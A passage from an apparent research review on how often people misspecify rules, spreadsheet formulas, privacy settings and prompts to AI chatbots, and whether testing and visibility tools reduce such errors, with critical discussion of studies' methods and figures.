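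The 80% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how often people failed to write what they meant. Nandi and Ernst inferred what the owners wanted from the scripts, which they assumed were correct, instead of asking the owners. They then inspected the rules themselves to confirm that triggers were missing. The owner of the Christmas lamps, for example, may have wanted them to come on in the morning and been happy to use the switch in the evening.

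The method also appears to count some sensible rules as faulty. For example, a rule might flash a lamp when the doorbell rings, if somebody is asleep. Its script checks whether anyone is asleep, so by TrigGen's definition, falling asleep should also trigger the rule, but then the lamp would flash whenever someone fell asleep. Researchers recommend rules that pair one event with one state to avoid the window problem, and the check could report many of them as incomplete.

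The owners were also not typical end users. They wrote their scripts in a language that resembles Java, and Palekar and colleagues describe openHAB as a system for technically skilled programmers. People without training might well have left out more, so the choice of participants may understate the problem rather than overstate it.

McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 smart-home users. The survey included patterns in sets of rules that earlier researchers had labelled as problems, such as two rules with opposite effects. Participants did not necessarily see these patterns as undesirable, so a tool that counts them will count some rules that do what their owners want.

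Correct rules can also combine to produce a wrong result. In an example from the same study, Bob has one rule that locks his door at 7pm and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. He gets home at 8pm and assumes that the first rule will lock the door behind him, but it stays unlocked because 7pm has passed. Checking each rule separately would reveal no error, so an error rate per rule would not count this mistake.

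McCall and colleagues also tested whether people could state what they wanted as a policy for software to check. Participants filled in templates such as "[state] should [always/never] be active while [state]" for goals that included closing the windows when it rains. Within this one kind of task in one survey, the share who wrote an appropriate policy ranged from none in some scenarios to more than 90% in others. The researchers partly blame confusingly worded templates. Neither end of the range is a reliable measure of how well people can express themselves.

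### Rules that sort and restrict

Email filters should avoid most trouble with timing, since the arrival of a message is clearly an event. People can still choose the wrong condition, as in the earlier example of a rule that looked for the word "Invoice". Researchers have compared comment filters with prompts to a language model, but they don't seem to have measured how often people's everyday email filters do what they intended.

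More evidence comes from rules about who may see or change something, such as file permissions in Windows XP. In an experiment with 24 users, a redesigned interface for setting these permissions, called Salmon, made people up to four times as accurate on a representative task. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so people using the original interface were right at most a quarter of the time on that task. Salmon also cut "goal errors" by 94%. These are roughly mistakes about what needs doing, rather than slips in doing it. The low accuracy therefore had a lot to do with the interface and shouldn't be treated as a fixed human error rate.

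The best comparison of intentions with settings is Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin's study of Facebook users, *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*. The researchers measured what participants intended to share and looked for settings that did not match. They then asked the participants whether these mismatches were real violations, a step missing from the openHAB check. All 65 participants confirmed at least one, according to the researchers' summary, which is quoted in the NNSquad mailing-list post *Important Study (Columbia U.)*.

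The 100% result counts people, each of whom may have shared hundreds of items, which makes it sound worse than anything in the spreadsheet research. By the same formula as for spreadsheets, someone with 200 posts and photos, each with a 1.5% chance of reaching the wrong audience, has about a 95% chance of at least one violation. (The 200 and the 1.5% are invented, and in reality one wrong setting can expose a whole album.) Everyone can therefore have an error even if the settings are right for nearly everything each person shares.

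The same summary reports that most users "cannot or will not fix such errors". Users who can't fix a setting have a problem with the interface, but those who won't may not mind the error much, like the spreadsheet makers who left a wrong formula alone because it gave the right answer.

Some of the violations may also have come from defaults that somebody else set and users never looked at. Liu, Gummadi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, compared users' expectations with reality partly to improve the defaults. Other violations were unavoidable because the available settings could not express the right policy. Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi gave Facebook users realistic scenarios of this kind and found that simply alerting them to potential errors was ineffective.

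### What the rates count

The figures below can't be averaged into a single error rate for rules, because some are per task, some per rule and some per person. Where researchers set the tasks, they usually chose ones likely to cause mistakes, so the results overstate how often everyday rules go wrong. The openHAB and Facebook studies looked at people's own rules and settings, but of the two, only the Facebook study asked people what they had wanted.

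| Study | People | Task | What the rate counts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackenbury and colleagues | 153 online participants | Predict what ready-made rules will do | Predictions, compared with and without a bug | Higher with a bug for most of ten classes |
| McCall and colleagues | 447 smart-home users in the whole survey | Write a policy for a given goal | People, separately for each scenario | From under 10% to 100% |
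| Nandi and Ernst | Authors of 96 openHAB rules | None set, since these were their own rules | Rules with a missing trigger, according to a tool | 80% |
| Windows XP permissions experiment | 24 users across the experiment | Set file permissions | Attempts at one representative task with the original interface | At least 75%, inferred from the fourfold improvement |
| Madejski and colleagues | 65 Facebook users | None set, since these were their own settings | People with at least one violation they confirmed | 100% |

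## Does seeing and testing the behaviour reduce errors in spreadsheets and rules?

People who check a spreadsheet find only about 60% of its errors, even though they can click on any cell and read its formula. This detection rate is the average Panko gives for nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

One reason may be that people can see the formula but not most of its behaviour. A cell shows only the result for the current numbers, so the reader has to imagine the results for others. The behaviour of rules is even harder to see, because nothing happens until the trigger occurs. Researchers have therefore built tools that show more of the behaviour, or how much of it someone has tested.

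Such tools could help people make fewer errors, find more of the existing ones, fix more of them, or judge better whether any are left. These outcomes don't always go together. Someone can find an error and fix it incorrectly, or begin to doubt a spreadsheet without correcting it.

### What people miss when they check

Some spreadsheet errors are much easier to see than others. For *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2004), Warren Anderson planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience, to look for them. They found 37% on average, and nobody found them all. While 57% of the participants noticed a sum that included extra cells, only 15% noticed a number stored as text and only 6% noticed an error in a lookup formula. A number stored as text can look like any other number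 on the screen, but Excel leaves it out when it adds up a column.

Panko warns that people rarely detect omissions, especially when the spreadsheet's maker misunderstood the situation. Anderson's results seem to conflict with this, because the error his participants found most often, at 58%, was a formula with a missing variable. Some omissions may be easier to see than others. Anyone who thinks about a labour cost calculated from hours alone will see that it needs an hourly wage, but a list of invoices looks complete even when the credit notes are missing.

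Spreadsheets aren't unusually hard to check. Proofreaders find 66% of the more complex spelling errors, and programmers who inspect code alone find only 20% to 40% of its errors. Software companies therefore inspect code in teams.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, tested team inspection on a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Sixty students working alone found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, which raised the figure to 83%. The improvement came only from pooling what members had already found. No group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

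If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three students together would have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. They found fewer because they tended to miss the same errors. As an invented example, suppose each person has a 95% chance of finding each of the easy errors, which make up half the total, and a 31% chance of finding each of the hard ones. One person still finds 63% on average. Three people find nearly all of the easy errors and 67% of the hard ones, or about 84% overall. This would also explain why Panko's groups helped most with the types of error that individuals found difficult.

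Even team inspection leaves many spreadsheets wrong. At the laboratory cell error rate, a result that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance of containing an error. That chance falls to about 79% if one person finds and fixes 60% of the errors, and to about 49% if a team finds and fixes 83%.

### What automatic flags find

The detection study that reprinted Anderson's results also tested two error-checking tools, Excel's built-in checker and Spreadsheet Professional. It used 44 spreadsheets built by business students, containing 97 errors the students had made by accident. Other students, working without tools, found 54 of the errors (56%). Five students who already knew where the errors were judged whether the tools had usefully flagged each one. Four recorded no useful flags, and the fifth recorded five.

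The study divides these five flags by 970 chances (97 errors, five judges and two tools) to get a success rate of 0.52%. This makes the tools look worse than they were, because all five judges assessed the same two tools on the same errors. If we count errors, as for the human checkers, the most generous judge thought the software had caught five of 97, or about 5%, which is still very poor. Aurigemma and Panko (2014), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, also concluded that the tools did very badly on every category of error.

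The kind of error explains much of this. About 84% of the errors were planning mistakes, meaning that the student had the wrong idea before typing anything. A formula that correctly carries out a wrong idea contains nothing for the software to flag. People also detected a smaller share of planning mistakes (48%) than of slips in carrying out a plan (69%).

Tools look much better in studies with planted errors. In one study with 17 planted errors, the best tool caught 84%. Researchers may plant errors that are easy to define, which are often the kind that software can recognise.

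Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 working spreadsheets also seems to favour the tools. Of the errors they found, they credited about 80% to checks with automated tools and 18% to reading the formulas. These percentages exclude any planning mistakes that both the tools and the auditors missed. More than half of the tools' share came from maps that show which cells have similar formulas. A person has to interpret such a map, so it is closer to visibility than to automatic detection.

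### Showing how much someone has tested

Another way to check a spreadsheet is to type in some numbers and see whether the result is right. Researchers at Oregon State University based a method called "What You See Is What You Test" on this idea and tried it in Forms/3, a research spreadsheet program. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, by Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, explains how it works.

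Suppose a shop owner gives 10% off orders of £500 or more. She puts the value of an order in cell A1 and calculates the price in B1:

`=IF(A1>500, A1*0.9, A1)`

The software first lists the links between cells, which are the ways one cell's formula can use another cell's value. This formula has four. The comparison with 500 counts as two links, one for when it is true and one for when it is false. The other two are `A1*0.9` and the final `A1`. The owner hasn't tested any of them yet, so B1 has a red border.

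She types 300 into A1 and sees a price of 300, which is right, so she ticks a box in the corner of B1. The software then marks the links it used, the false comparison and the final `A1`, as tested. Two of the four links are now tested, so the border turns purple. If she types 400, a tick would add nothing, because the formula uses the same two links. If she types 600, a question mark appears in the box, which means a tick would test something new. She sees a price of 540, ticks it, and the border turns blue, which means the formula is fully tested.

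In a larger spreadsheet, her tick would also count towards testing any earlier formulas that fed into the result. A gauge shows what percentage of the sheet's links have been tested. If she later edits a formula, the software marks every link the edit could affect for retesting.

Users who can't think of suitable numbers can press a button called "Help Me Test", and the software searches for some, though it doesn't always find them. Some links can't be tested with any input, and no general method can identify all such links, so a border may stay purple however long someone tries.

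The shop owner's formula is wrong even though its border is blue. An order of exactly £500 should cost £450, but she wrote `>` instead of `>=`, so the customer pays the full £500. The colours show which parts of the formula she has tried, but she didn't try an order of exactly £500. They also rely on her ticks being right, and they can't show a link to a cell she forgot to include.

*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) summarises the team's experiments, nearly all of which used business students. People with the coloured borders tested more of the spreadsheet, with fewer redundant tests, than people without them. When asked to change an existing spreadsheet, they also made more correct changes. The paper describes these differences as statistically significant but doesn't give their size.

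The result on changes is more persuasive than the result on testing, because making a correct change is separate from covering links. The experimenters measured testing by the share of links covered, which is what the borders display, so we would expect people with the borders to score higher. Cook and colleagues add that, in all their experiments, people who used the team's tools had a more appropriate level of confidence in their spreadsheets. This may be because a purple border shows that the work isn't finished.

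The evidence for Help Me Test is thinner. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the team's studies, describes one in which 12 people changed a spreadsheet while talking through the task. The six who had the Help Me Test button did much better than the six who didn't. Those six tried their own numbers for as long as they could and used the button when they got stuck.

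### Ranges that can contradict a formula

The Oregon State team also let users state what values a cell should have, usually as a range such as "0 to 8". Programmers call such a statement an assertion.

Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, use the example of a weekly pay sheet. Nobody can be credited with more than eight hours a day, so the user gives each weekday a range of 0 to 8 and the weekly total a range of 0 to 40. The software also calculates a range for the total from its formula. If the formula adds up the five days correctly, this range is also 0 to 40. If it includes Tuesday twice, the calculated range is 0 to 48, and the software circles the two conflicting ranges in red.

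This kind of check has an advantage over ticking values, because the user only needs to know something general about the total, not the right total for any particular week. But a range can't catch every error. If the formula included Tuesday twice and left out Wednesday, both ranges would be 0 to 40.

In a 2002 experiment, two groups looked for errors in spreadsheets with coloured borders, and one group also had assertions. The group with assertions found significantly more errors, found them faster and was better at fixing them. However, computer scientists had written the assertions in advance, so this group had extra correct information about what the spreadsheets should do. The experiment shows that good assertions help, but it doesn't show that end users will write any.

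Wilson and colleagues therefore asked whether people would write assertions of their own, and gave 16 business students no instruction in them. When a student pressed Help Me Test, the software suggested a range for some cells. The range was usually wrong on purpose, such as "-1 to 0" for the hours someone worked on Monday. The researchers hoped this would make people curious enough to read the short explanation and correct the range.

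Fifteen of the 16 students entered assertions, and 95% of the 279 assertions they created were correct. They took more than 13 minutes on average to enter one in their first task, but less than four minutes in their second. Their ratings of their spreadsheets' correctness also tended to match the results. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the students' assertions reduced errors.

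How the software draws attention to a problem also matters. In *Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging*, Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues compared those 16 students with 22 new ones, who received the same messages but also saw them in pop-up boxes. They saw an average of 46 boxes each and had to close each one before continuing.

Students with and without pop-ups fixed errors at about the same rate in their first task. In the second, those without pop-ups fixed 0.26 errors a minute, compared with 0.16 for those with them. The students without pop-ups also answered 67% of questions about assertions correctly, compared with 46% for the other group. Their self-ratings predicted how many errors they had fixed, but the other group's did not.

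Robertson and colleagues think the pop-ups made people lose track of what they were holding in memory. The students who got them edited fewer formulas and relied more on Help Me Test, which requires less thought about how cells connect. Their explanation seems plausible, but they reused the first group from the earlier study instead of assigning all 38 students at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

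### Telling people where to look

StratCel, an add-in for Excel, makes a to-do list of the formulas in a spreadsheet, grouping copies of the same formula into one item. The user marks each item as checked or as something to return to. StratCel also flags formulas that differ from their neighbours, since these are often wrong.

In *A Strategy-Centric Approach to the Design of End-User Debugging Tools*, Grigoreanu, Burnett and Robertson tested StratCel on a college grade book with 12 errors. They compared five people from a knitting circle and an archery club, who used StratCel, with eight people who had used ordinary Excel in an earlier study.

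| | Errors found, of 12 | Errors fixed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| StratCel (5 people) | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary Excel (8 people) | 4.5 | 2.0 |

People with StratCel found twice as many errors as the Excel group and fixed four times as many. Two of the five StratCel users called themselves novices, and both found at least as many errors as anyone in the Excel group. The users also found two errors that the researchers had not known about.

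Six of the 12 errors were formulas that didn't match their neighbours, and StratCel had already marked all six. All five StratCel users found and fixed them. They found an average of three of the other six errors, so the automatic marks account for a large part of the improvement. Excel also shows warnings, as green triangles, but so many were false alarms that most of the Excel group failed to find the mismatched formulas. StratCel left out most of the other warnings.

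The fourfold difference is only a rough estimate, because the study had five users and its comparison group came from another study. One user also pointed out that it is very easy to tick an item off the list without having looked at it properly.

### Tests that stay with the spreadsheet

Kulesz, Käfer and Wagner (2016), in *Spreadsheet Guardian*, designed a tool for people who share spreadsheets with colleagues who later change them. A person who knows the spreadsheet chooses some inputs, works out the right results separately, and saves both as a test. The tool reruns the test in the background whenever anyone edits the spreadsheet, and warns them if the results no longer match. People who just tick a value on the screen as correct, without working it out separately, may accept a wrong number because it looks reasonable.

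The researchers studied 29 end users and 42 computer science students. Fifteen of the end users wrote tests, and all of them supplied sensible values. The other 14 and all the students had to extend a spreadsheet that compares phone tariffs, some with four of these tests in place and some without. All of them also had ordinary automatic checks. Some lookup formulas relied on column numbers that the researchers had hidden in white text on a white background, so anyone who inserted a new column had to update the hidden numbers by hand.

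The tests did not reduce errors. Only three of the 14 end users and four of the 42 students finished with a correct spreadsheet. The tests made no significant difference for the end users, and the students without tests did significantly better than those with them.

The tests did seem to improve the students' judgement of their own work. Thirteen students without tests were confident in a spreadsheet that was wrong, compared with four students with tests. Nine students with tests had strong doubts about a spreadsheet that was wrong. They apparently saw from the warnings that something had broken but couldn't work out how to fix it. Their doubts still had some value, because someone who knows a total is wrong can at least avoid using it.

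### Warning people about their own error rate

A simple warning might also reduce overconfidence. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) asked 55 students to build two spreadsheets, one for an income statement and one for the wall task. Before they started, he told 28 of them that 80% of earlier participants had got the income statement wrong and 40% had got the wall task wrong.

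Seven of the 28 students he warned (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 he didn't warn (7%), a difference of about five people. This difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a warning could make people do worse. The result is promising but needs repeating with more people.

Before building anything, the students who were warned put their chance of an error at 56% on average, compared with 37% for the others. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 43% and 31%, and the difference was no longer significant. Both groups had become more confident while working, as Panko expected.

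Poor arithmetic may also contribute to overconfidence. The students overestimated the chance of an error in any one cell, putting it at 12.5% on average. At that rate, the 25-cell wall spreadsheet would have a 96% chance of containing an error, but even the students Panko had warned put it at only 53%, which was too low.

### Seeing what rules will do

A person can test a formula by typing in a number, but to test a rule about coming home in the rain, they would have to wait for rain or use a simulation.

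*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, a tool that checks each new rule against the rules a person already has. It follows the chain of events that the new rule could start and looks for rules that set each other off endlessly, give a device contradictory commands, or do the same thing twice. If EUDebug finds a problem, it shows a warning, and the user can step through a simulation of what would happen.

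Fifteen students with no programming experience entered 12 rules that the researchers had written. Together, these rules produced five problems, and each time a rule completed a problem, the students decided whether to keep that rule.

| Problem | Students who discarded the rule, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Coming home turns the kitchen lamp both on and off | 14 |
| Locking the office door arms a camera, which unlocks the door | 15 |
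| A photo passes from phone to Dropbox to Facebook and back to the phone, endlessly | 12 |
| Playing a song produces two similar tweets | 13 |
| Coming home turns the lamp on and also starts a colour effect | 3 |

The students were right to keep the last rule if they liked coloured light, and most said the overlap didn't bother them. A warning therefore has to leave the decision to the user, as EUDebug does.

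The students could discard a rule without understanding it, and only nine of the 15 correctly explained the endless loop. Some of the others thought that the photo would just appear twice. All of them saw the warnings, so the study can't show how many problems they would have noticed without them. The students also hadn't chosen the rules themselves. EUDebug checks for conflicts between rules, so it may miss a forgotten condition in a single rule.

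Zhang and colleagues instead gave people tools for repairing faulty rules, which took their feedback about what should or should not have happened in the past and changed the rules to fit. People repaired more rules with these tools than without them. Such feedback could reveal a forgotten condition, but only after the rule has gone wrong. Someone who comes home to a dark porch knows that the light should have been on, even if she never thought to cover that situation in the rule.

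The results of file permission settings can also be hidden. Windows combines a person's own settings with those of every group she belongs to, and the result is her effective permission. If one group's settings allow access to a file and another's deny it, the denial normally overrides the permission, so she can't open the file. Salmon, the redesigned interface that made people up to four times as accurate at setting permissions, displayed effective permissions alongside the settings that produced them. It also changed other parts of the screen, so this display may not account for the whole improvement.

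### Which of the four outcomes changed

The table covers the spreadsheet studies that had a comparison, and a dash means that the study did not report the outcome.

| What people were given | Errors made | Errors found | Errors fixed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other people to check with (Panko) | – | 83% instead of 63% | – | – |
| Borders that show what they have tested (Cook and colleagues) | Fewer when changing a spreadsheet | – | – | Better judged |
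| Ready-made ranges (Cook and colleagues) | – | More, and faster | More | Better judged |
| Notices without pop-ups (Robertson and colleagues) | – | – | More, in the second task only | Better judged |
| A to-do list with mismatched formulas marked (Grigoreanu and colleagues) | – | Twice as many | Four times as many | – |
| Stored tests (Kulesz and colleagues) | No fewer | – | – | Better judged by the students |
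| A warning about the error rate (Panko) | Fewer | – | – | Lower at first, unclear afterwards |

The evidence is weakest on whether people make fewer errors, mainly because most of these studies gave people a spreadsheet that already contained errors. The warning seems to have reduced errors during building, but it didn't show people what their own formulas did. Confidence improved most consistently, even where the spreadsheets were no better. People found and fixed more errors when a tool pointed to a specific cell or contradiction, which gave them somewhere to start.

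Many of these studies used students, but this may matter less than it seems. In one study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users checked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. Planted errors are a problem mainly for judging software. People found 63% of planted errors across eight earlier experiments and 56% of the students' natural errors, a much smaller drop than the tools showed.

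The small size of the tasks is a bigger concern. A person with two small spreadsheets and half an hour for each can look at every cell, but nobody can do that with thousands of formulas. In a large spreadsheet, a to-do list or a map of similar formulas might be more useful, while ticking values one at a time would probably become impractical.

Most participants also had a written description of what the spreadsheet was supposed to do, so they could compare it with the spreadsheet and notice a difference. The designer who wants to send her accountant the large invoices has no such description to check her list against.

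## How often do people misspecify instructions to AI assistants?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people misspecify instructions to AI assistants in general. The nearest figure comes from an Oxford experiment in which members of the public described a medical problem to a chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the chatbot needed. Other figures range from 3.6% to 93%, mostly because they count different things.

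Conversation logs show what people wrote but not what they wanted, so researchers can rarely compare the two. Surveys and complaints cover only the problems that users noticed. In an experiment, researchers know the goal because they set it, but this means that participants don't have to work out what they want.

### What people type

The most detailed log study covers professional programmers, who aren't end users in the sense used here. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) studied a feature of Google's internal code editor. A programmer selects some code, types a short request such as "simplify this", and accepts or discards the model's suggested edit. The logs cover four weeks in January and February 2025, so the model is old by now.

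About 7% of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word, within ten minutes and at almost the same place in the code. A few programmers sent the same prompt up to 13 times. Nam and colleagues also looked at about 108,000 pairs of consecutive prompts about similar code, and in about 20% of the pairs the two prompts were identical. This second figure is presumably higher because it leaves out requests that had no follow-up.

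Someone who sends the same prompt twice is probably unhappy with the result, but the prompt may have been fine, since the model can answer it differently the second time. The 7% also leaves out programmers who were unhappy and gave up on the feature. After rejecting an edit, programmers were more likely to start typing the code themselves (33.5%) than to send another request (24.3%).

To find out what the prompts lacked, the researchers needed failed requests where they could tell what the programmer had wanted. Some programmers had submitted a corrected version. For others, the researchers looked at the same code 30 minutes later and checked by hand that the changes matched the request. They gave a language model the prompt, the code, the failed edit and the desired edit, and asked it what the prompt was missing. Three researchers then sorted the answers for 72 requests into five kinds of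 underspecification, with up to two kinds per request.

| What the prompt left out | Example | Requests, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | "fill result vector" doesn't give the type of the vector | 28 |
| How to make the change | "replace with read -r-p" doesn't explain how to store what the user types | 28 |
| The purpose of the change | "make it simpler" doesn't mention behaviour that has to stay the same | 12 |
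| Facts about the rest of the code | A request to add a library doesn't give its location | 11 |
| Where the change applies | "surround values with #" doesn't specify which values | 6 |

Of the 72 prompts, 67 (93%) seemed to leave something out. The researchers chose requests that had already failed, so this isn't an error rate for prompts in general. The language model used to identify what was missing was also given the right answer, and almost any three-word prompt looks incomplete in hindsight.

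More convincingly, 43 of the 72 requests (60%) produced the desired edit once the language model had rewritten the prompt with the missing details, so omissions probably contributed to more than half of these failures. A 2026 account of the same research, *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*, treats frequent re-prompting as a sign that developers struggle to communicate what they intend.

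WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older ChatGPT models, represents the public better. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) took 211,414 opening requests from it, made by 18,964 people between April 2023 and May 2024, and separated the task from any context the person supplied. For example, "Write an article about jogging" is a task with no context.

Zhu and colleagues compared the first and 20th requests of people who had used the chatbot for more than two weeks. Most of the first requests stated only the task, while the 20th more often included context. These people may have learned that the chatbot needed more information. But "context" also includes any text the user pastes in, so some of them may have switched from asking for new articles to asking for summaries of existing ones.

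A bare request isn't necessarily underspecified either. Two people can type the same request for an article about jogging when one would be happy with any such article and the other needs 300 words for a running club's newsletter. Only the second has left something out, so no one can tell from the sentence alone whether it is underspecified.

Follow-up messages offer a little more information, because people sometimes use them to correct themselves. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, examined 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. The common kinds of follow-up, which appeared in 18% to 30% of sessions, included restating or elaborating the original request, asking questions about the text, requesting more versions and changing the style.

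These percentages are shares of sessions with at least two user messages. The researchers started with 20.5 million Bing Copilot sessions and had 2.8 million left after removing those with a single message and those not in English. The share of all sessions in which people restate a request must therefore be lower, possibly much lower.

Some follow-ups aren't prompted by a mistake. In one example, a knife maker asks for an eye-catching email subject and then for ten more, which is a normal way to look for ideas. Researchers also can't rely on users to point out failures, because explicit praise, explicit criticism and polite replies each appeared in only 1% to 5% of sessions.

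### Logs with the purpose attached

One way around this problem is to ask people what they were trying to do. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had 26 college students use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and submit conversations, saying what each was for and how it went. Of the 194 usable conversations, 45 (23%) failed by the students' account. In 15 of these (about 8% of the 194), the main problem was that ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant.

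The 8% is probably the closest figure to a misunderstanding rate for real requests, but it doesn't show who was responsible. One student pasted a passage with quotation marks and bracketed ellipses, and was frustrated that ChatGPT didn't recognise it as a quotation. The student could have prevented this by typing "this is a quotation", though most human readers wouldn't have needed to be told.

The students also chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. This could have raised the failure rate if bad experiences were more memorable, or lowered it if students held back embarrassing ones. A sample of 26 students at one university is also too small to support firm conclusions.

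The study is more useful as a check on the other log studies. Conversations with follow-ups failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. Follow-ups are therefore only a weak sign of trouble, since 70% of the conversations that had them did not fail. The students in the 12% got a bad result and left without typing anything that would reveal it in a log. One student sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation four out of five, and noted separately that about 10% of it was inaccurate.

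### What people complain about

By one count, 3.6% of the problems that chatbot users report are failures of task comprehension, meaning that the chatbot did not understand what it was supposed to do. This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many instructions people gave or how many of those were wrong.

Suppose users report 1,000 problems and 36 of them (3.6%) are about task comprehension. If a new model eliminates 500 of the other problems, such as invented facts, the share doubles to 7.2%, even though people write the same instructions and the chatbot misunderstands just as many.

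In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected popular Reddit threads that mentioned any of seven chatbots, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. After filtering, they had 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments, which a language model sorted by type of risk. Problems with validity and reliability, such as factual errors and inconsistent answers, made up an average of 61.3% of reports across the chatbots.

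A misspecified instruction only gets into such a collection if the user notices the bad result, blames the chatbot and posts about it. Someone who realises that she forgot to mention credit notes has much less reason to complain on Reddit than someone who gave a clear instruction and saw the chatbot ignore it. Complaints about task comprehension therefore leave out many of the users' own mistakes and include many of the chatbot's.

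Automatic sorting is also less reliable for small categories. Li and colleagues' language model chose the right broad category for 87% of 200 hand-coded entries. That is accurate enough to show that reliability is the most common complaint, but wrongly sorted entries could make up a large share of a category that contains only a few percent of the reports.

### What people leave out when researchers know the goal

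In experiments, researchers can compare what people wrote with what they were supposed to achieve. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known, in which people without expertise in AI wrote prompts for a recipe chatbot. The participants struggled and avoided testing their prompts systematically. The study explains how people go wrong but doesn't measure how often, and the model it used is now outdated.

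To measure how often people misspecify instructions, researchers have to convey the goal without giving participants wording they can copy. In an earlier study, young learners received programming problems written by experts, and 32% of their prompts copied the experts' text word for word. Those prompts don't show how well the learners could explain a problem themselves.

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, avoided this by showing participants only examples of what a program should do. In an invented example, a participant might see that the program should return 3 for "banana", 0 for "kiwi" and 1 for "Apple", and type "count how many times the letter a appears". This leaves unclear whether a capital "A" counts, although the "Apple" example shows that it does.

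Nguyen and colleagues studied 120 students at three US institutions who had each finished one programming course. Each student described eight problems, from a set of 48, to a model that wrote the code. The software tested the code automatically and told the students whether it worked, so they didn't have to find the errors themselves. Even with this help, and with problems at their own level, they struggled to write the descriptions and to improve them. The researchers argue that people with no training, who would also have to judge the code, must find the task even harder.

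This seems right about the descriptions, but the failures are dated. A newer model might well guess that "Apple" should count, and the student would then get a working program from an equally incomplete instruction. A study of success rates would show an improvement even though only the model had changed.

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether beginners' prompts fail because they lack technical vocabulary or because they leave out information. The researchers changed the technical terms in prompts and traced how students edited their prompts after a failure. The information in a prompt predicted whether it would succeed, while poor vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students also got stuck making trivial edits. This is mildly encouraging for end users, who are unlikely to know the jargon but may be able to add a missing fact.

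### The Oxford medical experiment

The best evidence about the general public comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about someone with a health problem. Participants had to decide what kind of care the person needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name any conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

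The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. Misspecification can explain only part of this drop of 60 percentage points.

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with people, compared with 94.7% when it had the full scenario. Llama 3 fell from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+ from 90.8% to 73.2%. Incomplete messages probably account for much of this fall of 18 to 32 points, though the models also misread some messages. The rest of the overall drop came later, when people had seen a relevant condition on the screen but left it out of their answer.

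That last step was hard because the chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The conditions people chose were correct 39% of the time, only slightly more often than the full list. This is a problem with checking an answer, much like checking a spreadsheet, and clearer instructions would only partly solve it.

To see what people had left out, the researchers read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them (53%), the user's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In the other nine (30% of the sample), the user never did.

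With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The setting may also have raised or lowered the share. Participants had every symptom written down, which should have made omissions less likely, although the researchers had mixed in irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history. But participants were earning £2.25 for the study and weren't ill, so they had less reason to be thorough than someone with a frightening headache.

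Some people asked the wrong question instead of leaving something out. A user who asks "Could this be related to stress?" wants to know what is wrong, but is likely to get an answer about stress. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose, to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted what they hadn't told it. Someone reading the transcript would count this as an omission, but it was reasonable.

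A missing symptom is also a slightly different mistake from a missing condition in a rule. The designer who forgets credit notes has left out something she wants, while the patient who forgets to mention a stiff neck has left out a fact. Patients usually all want to know what is wrong and what to do about it. The Oxford figure is therefore better evidence of how often people leave out facts than of how often they leave out something they want, and most of the errors in the research on rules are of the second kind.

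Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. Newer models would probably do better with the same messages. But the 53% figure depends less on the model than the other results do, because people write their first message before the chatbot replies. It could still change as people get used to chatbots, as the WildChat users seem to have done.

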